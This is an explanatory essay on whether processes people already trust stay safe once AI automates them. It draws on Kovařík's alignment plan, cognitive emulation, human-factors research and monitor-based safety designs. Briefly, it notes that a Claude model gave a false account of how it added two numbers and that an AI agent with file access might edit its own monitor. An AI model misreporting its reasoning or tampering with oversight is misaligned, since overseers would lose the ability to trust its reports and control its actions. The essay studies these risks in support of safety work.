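# Does a trusted human process stay safe when AI automates it?

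## The argument for automating processes that are already trusted

When people already trust a process, it is natural to infer that it will stay safe when a machine does it. Pocket calculators do sums that clerks used to do, for example, and people don't worry about it. In AI safety, the same reasoning underlies a proposal about which kinds of AI society could permit. "Safe" here means avoiding both ordinary harm, such as a wrong dose or a road accident, and the large-scale harm that concerns researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Their greatest fear is that people could lose control of these systems.

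Vojtěch Kovařík set out the carry-over argument in *My Alignment “Plan”*, a January 2024 post on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing AI alignment. If people already carry out a process without AI and trust it, then "automating that process and doing more of it is (probably) also safe". A trusted process is a procedure that people run without AI and that others accept as safe because of its record or logic.

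Kovařík did not endorse the plan that the argument belongs to. The post is labelled "descriptive, rather than normative", and it reconstructs the plan under which Kovařík's own choice of projects would make sense. Kovařík suspected that many others were relying on the same plan, alignment researchers because they had no better ideas and developers of more capable AI without having thought about it. On the plan's quality, Kovařík wrote, "I just don't have a better one." One reader replied that the plan would probably fail, but agreed that many people were following it without saying so.

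Kovařík's main fear is a "sharp left turn", a sudden and extreme growth in an AI's capability, possibly until it far outmatches everything around it. Kovařík knew of no good way to control such a system, and so hoped that people would agree not to build one. Kovařík expected that a halt to all AI progress would not last, but thought a restriction might hold better if it came with a white list of approaches that seem relatively safe. The carry-over argument is a test for entry to that list. Kovařík estimated that AI that passes would be slower and more expensive to build than ever-larger general models, but would eventually be enough to automate most of the economy. To be useful, the test therefore has to admit a wide range of AI and still exclude the dangerous systems.

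### What passes the test and what fails it

The calculator is the easiest case. People completely understand long multiplication, nobody expects it to cause a catastrophe when done on paper, and a machine that follows the same steps gives no new reason to expect one. Kovařík extends the point to much of "good old-fashioned AI", meaning programs written by hand, in which a researcher studies a problem, works out a method that a person could in principle follow, and translates it into instructions for a computer. Another example is cognitive emulation, the plan in Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) to build AI that reasons in human-like and understandable ways.

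The democratic example is conditional. Suppose that democracy reliably leads to good outcomes; then tools that make parts of it more efficient should be safe as well. Kovařík's instance is Polis, an open-source web application for gathering opinions from large numbers of people. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain its workings. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on the statements of others. The program keeps the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. From the table it draws a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike lie close together, using principal components analysis, a statistical method that dates from 1901. It sorts the people on the map into between two and five opinion groups, and then gives each statement a consensus score:

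score = P(group 1) × P(group 2) × …, where P = (1 + number in the group who agree) / (2 + number in the group who voted)

Suppose a group of 900 people and a group of 100 all vote. A statement that 90 per cent of the large group and 10 per cent of the small group accept has 82 per cent support overall, but its Polis score is only about 0.10. A statement that 60 per cent of each group accept scores about 0.36. Polis therefore ranks the second statement well above the first, while a show of hands would rank it below. Small and colleagues intend this to protect minorities, and it may well be an improvement. But it is a different rule from the majority vote, so trust in the majority vote does not justify trusting it.

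Polis also operates with far more people than a town meeting. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind it, puts vTaiwan, Taiwan's national consultation process, at over 200,000 people, and counts 33,547 participants in a single conversation that the German political movement Aufstehen held in 2018.

Officials have also begun using AI to read consultation replies. *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that the UK government's AI tool Consult sorted more than 50,000 replies to a review of the water sector into themes in about two hours, after which experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Consult's F1 scores, which measure overlap between two sets of labels from 0 to 1, were 0.79 and 0.82 against two expert groups, compared with 0.74 for one group against the other. This is good evidence that Consult agrees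 with people about as well as people agree with each other when sorting replies into themes. Consult also agreed with at least one group almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time, but those two figures are not comparable because Consult had two chances to find a match. Consultation involves more than sorting, and the review team still read the replies from stakeholders in detail by hand.

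Kovařík lists social media as a warning. People exchanged messages and shared news and ideas before the platforms existed, and nothing seemed wrong with that. The carry-over argument implies that a service that helps them do it more efficiently should be safe. Kovařík attributes the problem with this conclusion to scale, but the platforms also added a program that chooses what each person sees next. Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such a program on X by comparing its algorithmic feed with a chronological one. According to Nature Asia's summary, people who were given the algorithmic feed became more active on X, their policy priorities shifted to the right, and they tended to follow more conservative activists. Switching users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had little effect on their views or on whom they followed. The long history of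 people sharing news with one another provides no evidence about the effects of such a program, because they shared news without one.

Reinforcement learning fails the test. In this method, a system learns by trial and error from a reward, a number that stands for success. A robot arm can learn to grasp objects this way. Kovařík objects that the developers have to express their goal as a formal proxy, and the AI then runs an open-ended search for plans that score well on it. They can trust both the training procedure and the calculation that picks an action without knowing whether the action is safe. Reinforcement learning would pass only if there were reason to believe that every sequence of actions available to the system was safe.

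The same objection applies to any search over a sufficiently broad set of plans. A trusted process is a particular way of reaching a result, and a broad search may return a way that nobody has tried. How much this matters depends on what the plans can do. A classical chess program looks ahead through the possible moves, assumes the opponent will answer each with the strongest reply, and chooses the move that leaves it best off. It may play a move its programmers never foresaw, but it meets Kovařík's condition because every sequence of actions open to it is harmless, and the worst it can do is lose the game. The same search would not meet the condition if it controlled a company's payments.

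### The premises

In this argument, a process is a repeatable procedure that people carry out, with a starting point, a series of steps and a result. Examples are multiplying two numbers and sorting the replies to a consultation. Automating a process means having a machine do some or all of its steps. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on why people rely on machines, defines automation broadly as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". Scaling a process means running it many more times, faster or in more places than people did.

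Kovařík's sentence joins automation and scaling with an "and", but either can happen without the other. An office can automate a task and handle the same number of cases as before, or it can hire a thousand more clerks and automate nothing. With the two apart, the argument runs as follows:

1. People run a process without AI in a known setting.
2. There are good grounds for trusting that the process, run in that way, is safe.
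3. The automated version does what the human-run version did, closely enough for those grounds still to apply.
4. Running the automated version at a larger scale adds no serious harm that was absent before.
5. Therefore the automated process, at the larger scale, is probably safe.

Premises 1 to 3 alone support only the more modest conclusion that the automated process is probably safe at the old volume. Someone can accept that and reject premise 4. Even someone who is 90 per cent sure of each of premises 2, 3 and 4, and whose doubts about them are independent, should be only about 73 per cent sure that all three hold. That may be enough for sorting consultation replies under expert supervision, but it is a poor basis for automating anything whose failure nobody could reverse.

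Some of Kovařík's own reservations concern these premises. The line between what is and is not safe to automate is vague, and automation can have different effects once it spreads widely. Other reservations would remain even if every process passed the test. Competition in an automated economy could erode what people value, people could lose control of their future, and firms might no longer need to benefit people to succeed.

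### Three grounds for trust

Premise 2 requires good grounds, not just trust. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. That attitude can be wrong, and they call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities "overtrust".

People may trust a process because they understand its logic, as anyone who follows long multiplication can see why it gives the right product. They may instead trust its record, because they have used it many times with little harm, even if nobody can say exactly why it works. Or they may trust it because the people who run it are qualified and answer to someone for their mistakes. Lee and See give engineers as an example of this trust in a role. The public trusts engineers without knowing any of them personally, because education and regulation govern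 the profession.

The review divides the bases of trust in automation into performance (what the machine does), process (how it does it) and purpose (why its designers built it). Performance corresponds to the record and process to the logic. Purpose corresponds only loosely to accountability, since a designer can have good intentions without being accountable to anyone. Lee and See also report findings that trust is fragile when it has a single basis and tends to be stable when it has several. Trust in a new bridge usually has several bases. Engineers can check the calculations, similar bridges have stood for decades, and a qualified person has signed the drawings.

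Automation affects each of these grounds for trust differently. Trust based on understanding the process's logic still holds, provided the machine follows the same steps. A track record comes from the human-run version, so it is evidence about the machine only to the extent that the machine behaves the same way. People are accountable for the process, so if they leave it, someone else has to take on that accountability. Kovařík switches between these grounds from one example to the next without saying so. The calculator example is convincing because a calculator's logic is transparent, whereas the case for letting people exchange more messages rests on a track record. Much of the calculator example's credibility therefore shouldn't carry over to examples that rest on other grounds.

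### Written programs and learned models

Whether a machine follows the steps that people understood depends a lot on how it was built. In a written program, a person specifies the steps and others can read them. For a learned model, developers set up a structure with a very large number of adjustable values, and a training procedure changes those values until the outputs score well against examples or a reward, without anyone writing down the steps. An email filter could be built either way. A programmer might write a rule that blocks every message from a certain address, or people might label thousands of messages as "spam" or "not spam" and train a model to find the patterns that separate them.

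European law draws a similar line in a different place. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that only executes rules people defined, and list ordinary spreadsheets and the classical chess program among the exclusions. Expert systems do count as AI, even though human specialists supply their knowledge and rules, because the program draws its own inferences from them. Knowing that a system is classed as AI is therefore not enough to tell whether anyone can read its steps.

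Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted by Simon Willison (2025), describes training as specifying an objective and then searching the space of possible programs for a neural network that does well on it. On this view, a learned model results from a broad search over programs, much as a reinforcement learner's plan results from a broad search over actions. Kovařík excludes neural networks for a similar reason, but grants that someone who regards them as mere matrix multiplication could argue for including them.

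Addition shows how much a process can change while keeping its name. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested leading language models from 2024 and 2025 on adding pairs of whole numbers, with 100 sums at every length from one digit to a hundred. Every model that worked without running code fell well below 100 per cent accuracy as the numbers grew, and most made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. Many of the errors look like ones a tired clerk would make. The models shifted one number sideways against the other, carried a one when a column came to 9, or failed to carry when it came to 10. These types made up 92.4 per cent of the errors of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9 per cent of those of OpenAI's GPT-5. But GPT-5 was also more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which nobody would expect from the school method and which probably happens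 because GPT-5 takes in digits in groups of three.

A version of Gemini that could run code did far better, because it usually wrote a short program to do the sum. Its remaining errors came when it did not use the program or copied the answer wrongly. Newer models may add long numbers without errors. A calculator and a language model can both "automate addition", but only the calculator follows the logic that made people trust addition.

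A correct answer does not show which steps produced it. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at the AI company traced part of the computation inside one of its Claude models as it added 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. Fidelity is how closely an automated version of a process matches the human-run version, in both its outputs and its steps. Here the model's output matched that of the school method but its steps did not, and an inspector who relied on the model's account would have believed that both matched. Anthropic adds that its technique captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

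Written programs also go wrong. Small and colleagues disclose a bug in the part of Polis that adjusts the map for people who have voted on only a few statements. The program counted statements that moderators had removed as if those people had voted on them, which weakened the adjustment in heavily moderated conversations. The makers could identify the faulty step, work out which conversations it affected and plan a repair. Programmers couldn't correct a language model's missed carry in the same way, because no specific line of code causes it.

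## Conditions under which safety carries over

The carry-over argument requires an automated process to match the human-run one closely enough, and to add no serious harm when people run it more often. To check either requirement, it helps to write down where harm comes from:

expected harm = runs × probability of harm per run × severity

Expected harm is the average total harm over a period such as a year, and severity is the average harm from a harmful run. If a company sends 10,000 bills a year and one in 1,000 overcharges a customer, by £200 on average, the expected harm is £2,000 a year.

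### Four conditions

The probability of harm per run depends on which cases come in, how often the process gets them wrong and how often someone catches the mistake. Imagine an office where clerks decide which households receive an emergency heating payment, and where the harm is refusing a household that qualifies. Of every 100 claims, 95 are simple and 5 are complicated. The clerks wrongly refuse one in 1,000 of the simple claims and one in 50 of the complicated ones. A supervisor reviews the refusals and catches nine out of ten mistakes. The probability that a claim ends in a wrongful refusal is then:

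(0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02) × 0.1 = 0.000195, or about 2 in 10,000

Suppose a machine replaces the clerks. Their record applies to it only if it gives the same outputs as they did on each kind of case. A machine can fail this condition and still have high average accuracy. One that halves the mistakes on simple claims but wrongly refuses one complicated claim in ten is still right more than 99 per cent of the time, yet it causes almost three times as much harm as the clerks. A machine that made fewer harmful errors than the clerks on every kind of case would be safer than they were, but the evidence for that would have to come from the machine's own results, because the clerks' record covers only decisions made their way.

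The machine also has to receive the same mix of inputs as the clerks did. Suppose the office introduces an online form at the same time, which makes claiming so much easier that half of all claims are now complicated. The probability of a wrongful refusal rises to about 10 in 10,000, more than five times what it was, even if the machine decides every claim exactly as a clerk would.

The surrounding checks also have to stay in place. If managers drop the supervisor's review because they are pleased with the machine, wrongful refusals become ten times as common. Managers can even remove a check without noticing, because clerks catch some mistakes in ways nobody wrote down.

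The last condition is that harm grows no faster than volume. Doubling the number of runs doubles the expected harm only if the probability and severity of harm per run stay the same, and they may not. If the office wrongly refuses one household, a charity can lend that household a heater. If a single fault makes the machine refuse every household in a town during the same cold week, the charity runs out of heaters and each refusal does more harm. Correlated errors, the mistakes that several copies of a system make on the same cases, can cause this.

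Meeting all four conditions keeps the harm per run the same, but total harm can still rise with the number of runs. An office that decides 200 times as many claims at the old error rate will wrongly refuse 200 times as many households. That may be worthwhile if it also pays 200 times as many households that qualify, but people who accepted the old number of wrongful refusals haven't necessarily accepted the new one.

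### How much a clean record proves

Many trusted processes have no known serious failures. That record puts an upper limit on their probability of harm, but it doesn't show that the probability is zero.

Suppose people have run a process 50,000 times without serious harm. If the probability of harm per run is p, and one run doesn't affect another, the chance of getting through n runs without harm is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. A common convention is to find the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent, and to call it the 95 per cent upper bound:

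(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, the natural logarithm ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 50,000 clean runs, the upper bound is 3/50,000, or 6 in 100,000. If an automated version with the same probability of harm then runs 10 million times a year, the record is compatible with up to 600 serious harms a year.

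The true figure may be far lower, and the clean record can't tell us which it is:

| True probability of harm per run | Chance of 50,000 clean runs | Expected harms in 10 million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 99.5% | 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | 95% | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 61% | 100 |
| 6 in 100,000 | 5% | 600 |

A process that would harm 100 people a year at the larger scale therefore has a better than even chance of harming no one in a year at the smaller scale. To be 95 per cent confident that the process would cause no more than one harm a year at the larger scale, people would need to complete 30 million runs without harm, which would take 600 years at 50,000 runs a year.

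The calculation assumes that someone notices every serious harm. If people notice only half of them, the upper bound doubles from 600 to 1,200 a year. How much this matters depends on how severe the harms are, since 600 deaths would be far worse than 600 late letters.

The same arithmetic limits direct testing of the automated version. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, point out that researchers showed more than thirty years ago that testing alone cannot establish the safety of software that lives depend on. Engineers also need to know something about how the software works or have some control over it.

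### Copying a method and copying behaviour

Long multiplication can be trusted without a track record because the laws of arithmetic guarantee that it works for every pair of whole numbers, including pairs that nobody has ever multiplied. To multiply 23 by 45, a person splits the numbers into tens and units, multiplies the parts and adds 800 + 100 + 120 + 15 to get 1,035. A calculator that follows the same steps gives the right product for any numbers that fit in its memory. The method's probability of error is zero on every kind of case, so it doesn't matter which cases come up, whether anyone checks the answers or how many calculations the machine does. The remaining risks are a faulty chip, a mistyped number or a foolish use of the answer, and clerks who worked with pencils faced similar risks.

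The hand-written AI programs that Kovařík groups with the calculator also do whatever the original method does, if the translation is correct. If the rules for the heating payment overlook people who live on boats, a correct program will overlook them too. Few methods have been proved safe, so the case for such a program usually rests on the method's record, subject to the limits of the rule of three.

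A learned model usually copies behaviour. Suppose a heating payment goes to households with an income below £20,000, and to anyone over 80 whatever their income. Developers train a model on clerks' past decisions and test it on 1,000 more. If none of those 1,000 claims comes from someone over 80 with an income of £20,000 or more, a model that has learned only the income rule will match the clerks' decisions every time, but it will refuse an 85-year-old with a pension of £25,000.

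Adding test cases helps, but slowly. By the rule of three, a model that agrees with the clerks on all 1,000 test claims could still differ from them on as many as 3 claims in 1,000. At 10 million claims a year, that is 30,000 differences. Many may be harmless, or even improvements, but the test gives no information about them because none came up. This bound also applies only to claims like those in the test. The language models that added short numbers well and long numbers badly would have passed a test of short ones.

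### Which description people trust

Kovařík notes that someone might call a neural network mere matrix multiplication. That description makes the network sound as safe as a calculator. Matrix multiplication means multiplying rows of numbers by columns of numbers and adding up the results. A network does this many times, with some other simple operations in between, and a patient person could do every step on paper.

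A neural network can be unsafe even if every arithmetic step in it is trustworthy. For example, a network with one input could control a boiler by calculating 1 × temperature − 90 and turning the burner off if the result is above zero, so the boiler never gets much hotter than 90 degrees. If the numbers are −1 and +90 instead, the burner turns off when the water is cool and stays on when it is dangerously hot. Both versions do the arithmetic correctly, but the boiler's safety depends on which numbers are in the network and what its output controls.

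A description that fits both boilers can't be a reason to trust either of them. This suggests testing any claim that a process is already trusted by asking whether a harmful system could fit the same description. "Matrix multiplication" fails this test, and so does "people sharing news with each other", which fits both a chronological feed and one that a program arranges to hold attention. "Long multiplication" passes because anything that fits the description gives the right product.

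Trust in the parts can sometimes extend to the whole. It does for the calculator because a proof connects the single-digit steps to the final product. Nobody has a comparable proof that a large neural network will act safely, and Winther and Fredriksen judge that formally verifying deep networks with many parameters is not yet practical. Without a proof, the evidence has to be about what people actually trusted, such as the clerks' decisions about claims.

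### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, proposed cognitive emulation in February 2023, the fullest attempt to meet these conditions by design. It wanted to build AI whose abilities people could predict and limit, which it thought would be much easier than building AI that people could safely leave unsupervised. Such a system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess".

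Conjecture wanted to reproduce the logic of human thought without simulating brains. Any part of the system could be a neural network or ordinary code, but it had to produce what a person's reasoning would produce, with nothing unaccounted for happening in the background. Conjecture used "Magic" to mean computation that works without anyone knowing how. Developers would use as little of it as possible and keep track of where it was. The model for this was the programming language Rust, which protects against certain memory errors by default and makes programmers label any code that lacks the protection.

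The proposal also included a test. In any arrangement that involves people, it should be possible to "swap those humans for CoEms [cognitive emulations] without breaking or drastically altering their behavior". For instance, an accounts department that replaced three of its ten staff with emulations should work much as before. Conjecture called this a good way to tell whether developers were building real emulations or just "slightly fancier unaligned AGI", meaning general AI that doesn't reliably pursue what people intend.

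The swap test covers outputs, inputs and checks together, because the emulation takes over a person's job in that person's setting. Conjecture expected the checks to keep working because laws and institutions are designed around human limits. An auditor can hope to catch a dishonest bookkeeper partly because one bookkeeper can forge only so many invoices in a day. The auditor still has a chance of catching a dishonest AI if it stays within human abilities.

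The swap test checks only behaviour, so on its own it would have the same weakness as any set of test cases. Conjecture therefore also required that people understand the parts. It contrasted its approach with uploading, which means copying a particular person's brain into a computer. People might trust an upload because they trusted the copying, but the upload would still be a black box, whereas a cognitive emulation was supposed to be open to inspection.

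Five months later, Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) described the design in more detail. Developers would build libraries of small modules, each performing a specific task at human level, and use language models sparingly. They would avoid autonomous agents and swarms of agents, and keep a person in the loop. Conjecture expected this to replace the danger of AI that has its own aims with the more familiar danger of people misusing a tool.

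Many readers of the original proposal objected that it contained no method. One wrote that it "sounds like a wish to me, not like a research agenda". Conjecture had said it would share few technical details because its competitors were racing to build the most powerful AI they could, but another reader asked why anyone would keep a method for controlling powerful AI secret. In *Questions about Conjecure’s CoEm proposal* (2023), three readers asked for an example of an experiment the agenda would include. They also doubted that understanding a system would be enough to predict it, suggesting that someone who completely understood a two-year-old's brain still might not know what that brain could do at thirty. Conjecture replied that it would answer such questions in a post within a couple of weeks. A reader later asked whether it still planned to, and the thread shows no reply.

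A club player commented on the chess example that most of a person's skill at chess is an opaque feeling for which moves look good, and that AlphaZero, which learned the game by playing against itself, seemed to play the same way. Conjecture accepted that much of human intuition counts as Magic and that useful systems would need some of it. In that case, thinking like a human and being easy to understand are different goals, and they conflict most in the skills that people find hardest to explain.

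Conjecture conceded that its path would be slower and drew a comparison with chess programs. IBM's Deep Blue took a great deal of specialised human work, yet AlphaZero is stronger and in a sense simpler. Conjecture argued that the slower path was much safer, and later described the lower power of its systems as the point of the design. That is a good reason to choose the method only for a developer who is already careful. *A response to Conjecture’s CoEm proposal* (2023) adds that the pressures behind the existing race would remain, and that rivals might copy a successful design without copying its safety. One reader guessed that the work would take 10 to 15 years, while conventional AI would become catastrophically dangerous in about five. Cognitive emulation therefore seems to need the agreement Kovařík hoped for, to hold back more dangerous AI.

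Wei Dai, another commenter, questioned whether human institutions are safe enough to imitate, since companies run entirely by people had started the race that worried Conjecture. A reader replied that food and medicine are at least much safer than they were in Victorian times. Conjecture had claimed only that humanity has long experience of the conditions in which human thinking works tolerably well, or at least does limited damage, not that people are "inherently aligned". This is a fair reply to Wei Dai, but it makes the case for imitation depend on keeping to those conditions.

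That becomes hard when emulations are fast and numerous. One commenter pointed out that a single emulation working at human speed offers little that an employer couldn't get by hiring someone. A thousand emulations running a thousand times faster would do a million years of human work every year, and nobody has experience of an institution like that. Conjecture's rule against swarms and its insistence on a person in the loop partly meet this objection. But a person can review work only at human speed, so the more strictly developers keep a person in the loop, the less they gain from automating. The swap test replaces people one for one, so it doesn't show whether harm grows faster than the volume of work.

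The agenda became more concrete and less ambitious. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Conjecture founders Leahy and Alfour (2024) put better tools for programmers first and cognitive emulation last of five phases. They described cognitive emulation as speculation about where the work might lead. By December 2024, they had built an online platform for small AI programs and a language called CTAC, part programming language and part prompt, which they called an early proof of concept.

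Leahy and Alfour's clearest illustration was Voyager, a research project in which GPT-4 played the video game Minecraft by writing short programs and reusing them for harder tasks. They liked that the system stored what it learned as code that people could read. People could review each program before it ran, pause it while it ran or study the record afterwards. They also noticed that the library became messy, going from sensible programs, such as one for crafting a chest, to ones with names like "mineFiveCoalOresV2". A large collection of such programs may be nearly as hard to understand as a neural network, even though a person can read any one of them.

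In March 2026 Connor Leahy, who had led Conjecture from the start, announced that the project was ending and joined ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from AI. Neither of Conjecture's 2023 descriptions of cognitive emulation reports a trial of the swap test. The idea still usefully states what a designer would have to achieve, but there is little evidence that anyone can achieve it for difficult work.

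### Putting the safety around the AI

Conjecture wanted to make the AI trustworthy. Winther and Fredriksen, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, argue that engineers can often use AI safely without trusting it. In the heating office example, they would let the AI make mistakes at an unknown rate and focus on a check that reliably stops those mistakes.

In one of their examples, AI can run a car's adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic, because a separate system prevents collisions. The collision system can use radar and simple rules that engineers know how to verify. Railways and nuclear plants use the same idea. Railway signals change to "stop" when equipment detects a fault, and nuclear plants have separate systems to shut down the reactor. To keep the car in its lane without AI, the two researchers suggest a cable under the road that the car's sensors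 can follow, but this would work only on roads that had one.

They then consider adding AI to a plant that already has a working control program and an independent safety system. The engineers keep both and add a monitor. In each cycle of the control loop, the monitor checks the plant's state and decides whether the AI or the old program will act next. For safety, the engineers have to show only that the AI and the monitor can't interfere with the safety system. If the AI behaves strangely, the plant may shut down more often than it should, which is expensive but not dangerous. The AI can keep learning while it runs, because the safety argument doesn't depend on how the AI works internally.

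Safety still depends partly on the AI's reliability. Suppose a shutdown system fails once in every 10,000 times the plant needs it. If the plant needs it once a year, the expected rate is one failure every 10,000 years. If an erratic AI makes the plant need it 100 times a year, the expected rate rises to one failure a century. Engineers therefore have to limit how often the AI pushes the plant towards its limits, and the monitor helps them do this.

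Some plants have no independent safety system, and the old control program keeps them safe by itself. In that case, Winther and Fredriksen require evidence for three claims:

1. The monitor can detect that the plant has left defined bounds, and hand control back to the old program before the plant becomes unsafe.
2. The old program can keep the plant out of danger once it has control.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old program fail.

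The old program is also a trusted process whose range of inputs has changed. It used to run the plant all day, mostly in calm conditions, but now it takes over only when something is going wrong. Its record doesn't cover that job, so Winther and Fredriksen ask for evidence that it will still be safe as a backup. They add that the approach depends on how quickly the plant can change. A tank that takes an hour to overflow leaves plenty of time to switch programs, but a car on a motorway may leave less than a second.

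The two researchers confine their argument to physical systems and leave out the interaction between people and AI. In a boiler or a railway, engineers can say in advance which states are dangerous, and instruments can detect them. A wrongful refusal of a heating payment looks much like a rightful one, so no simple sensor will catch it, and a person or system that can judge the claim has to check it. A check's independence from the AI is also harder to establish in software. A mechanical relief valve opens under pressure whatever the AI does, but an AI agent that can edit files on a company's network may also be able to edit the monitor.

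## What people add to a process beyond its written steps

Winther and Fredriksen left people out of their argument, but a person is one of the checks in many automated processes. The main theoretical objection to relying on that person comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. When a machine takes over part of a job, the remaining work changes, and the person may get worse at it. The checks that made the human-run process safe can then weaken even though nobody has removed them.

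### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that designers of automated systems in industrial plants and aircraft often think of the operator as unreliable and try to automate the operator's work. They automate the easy parts and leave the person "to do the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". The person also has to watch the machine and take over if it fails.

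Taking over from an automated system requires skill. Experienced operators can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and correct, so the output swings back and forth. Physical skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and people acquire it only by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. Researchers have since measured a loss of skill among doctors who work with AI.

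The operator also usually has to take over after something has gone wrong, when the job calls for more skill than normal. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who responds to a sudden alarm has to act without that preparation.

Experiments on attention have shown that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour, which makes it hard to monitor a machine. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

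Even an attentive operator may be unable to judge the machine's decisions. A computer can decide faster than a person and take more factors into account, so the operator can't check each decision as it happens, only whether the results look acceptable. If the designers installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator also has no sound basis for overruling it, and Bainbridge called monitoring under these conditions "an impossible task".

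These problems get worse as the machine gets better, because an operator who rarely has to step in gets little practice. In the heating payment office, for example, the supervisor catches nine out of ten wrongful refusals. Suppose a machine makes half as many mistakes as the clerks did, but the supervisor gets used to seeing correct decisions and catches only six in ten wrongful refusals. Twice as many households would then wrongly go without the payment, even though the supervisor still reviews every refusal.

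Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or having them practise on simulators, though simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. The paper doesn't reject automation, and cites an experiment in which people performed a single simple task better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator.

### Why lists of strengths mislead

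A common way to decide what to automate is to ask whether a person or a machine does each task better. The best-known guide is a list in a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints its 11 statements. According to the list, people were better at recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, while machines were better at routine work, calculation and doing many things at once.

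Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject this method. MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at". They argue that automation forces people to adapt their skills and routines, so a designer can't automate one task and assume the others will stay the same. Critics call that assumption the substitution myth, a term de Winter and Dodou trace to a 1997 work by Sarter and colleagues. Dekker and Woods want designers to ask how people and machines can work well together.

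Mariners who plot positions on paper charts also check one another's work, share doubts and train one another, according to Lee and Seppelt in *Human Factors in Automation Design*. A designer who compared how well people and machines plot a position would choose the machine, and would probably not realise that plotting gave the crew a reason to talk.

Lee and Seppelt link the loss of these informal tasks to the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. After the ship lost its GPS signal, its navigation system began estimating its position from speed and heading. For more than 24 hours the crew trusted an electronic chart that showed the ship on course while it drifted miles away. They didn't act on signs from nearby boats, lights on the shore or the changing colour of the water.

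### Work as described and work as done

The carry-over argument treats a process as a series of steps. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, argue that the steps managers write down ("work-as-imagined") always differ from the ones staff carry out ("work-as-done"). They also argue that most systems work only because people adjust what they do to make up for the difference. In one case they cite, anaesthetic teams could use a new patient monitor only after relabelling its channels and rearranging its display before every operation, and the teams came to call the result the "normal" screen.

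*Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements* (McMillan, 2026) compared written procedures with actual work in a British veterinary hospital. The procedures listed seven steps for giving an animal a drug by infusion. McMillan used a survey of 45 staff to build a model with more than 40 connected activities. Some of the difference comes from describing the same work in finer detail, but staff also reported real departures from the procedures. In emergencies, they sometimes worked out doses in their heads instead of using the hospital's calculator. This got drugs to animals faster but led to more calculation mistakes.

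Home care staff in Norway find official guidelines "cookbook-like", according to *Navigating safety in practice*. Such guidelines are often written as if information is available and nobody interrupts, but the staff worked with frequent interruptions and changing prescriptions.

A program built from the written procedure would automate the work as described. A model trained on records of past work may come closer to how people actually did it, but it can learn only what was recorded. A pharmacy's records may show which medicine a patient received but not that the pharmacist hesitated over it. AI agents can also carry out a task differently from people, which makes it harder to know whether they still do the unrecorded parts.

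### Filling a prescription

In England, only a pharmacist may carry out the clinical check, which assesses whether a prescription is suitable for the patient. Elgebli, Hall and Phipps (2024), in *Protocols versus practice*, combined eight sets of written procedures for this check into a model with 28 detailed subtasks. They then asked 12 pharmacists to check three simulated prescriptions while thinking aloud.

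The pharmacists often skipped subtasks. None of them checked for allergies on the first two prescriptions, but nine did on the third, which included the antibiotic amoxicillin. None of the prescriptions stated what the medicines were for, yet ten pharmacists considered the purpose of the second prescription, for labetalol and aspirin. A senior pharmacist who later discussed the results recognised that combination and dosage as one seen only in pregnancy.

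Now imagine that a pharmacist receives a prescription for a child at ten times the usual dose. The pharmacist can do several things to prevent harm, and an automated version would need a substitute for each:

| What the pharmacist does | How it helps | What an automated version would need |
|---|---|---|
| Notices that the dose is odd | Catches a mistake that earlier checks missed | A way to recognise unusual cases, including kinds nobody listed |
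| Asks a colleague, the parent or the doctor | Brings in facts that aren't on the prescription | Someone to ask, and a way to tell when to ask |
| Delays | Keeps the medicine back until an answer arrives | Permission to leave a case unfinished |
| Refuses | Prevents the harm if the answer isn't good enough | Authority to turn down a customer or question a doctor |
| Answers for the result | Gives the pharmacist a reason to take the trouble | A person or company that bears the consequences |

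Written procedures can include some of these safeguards, but it is hard to write down when to use them. Asking seems to matter a great deal. *Impact of Dispensing Services in an Independent Community Pharmacy* counted the extra steps one pharmacy took to dispense medicines safely, and most involved contact with the patient or a caregiver.

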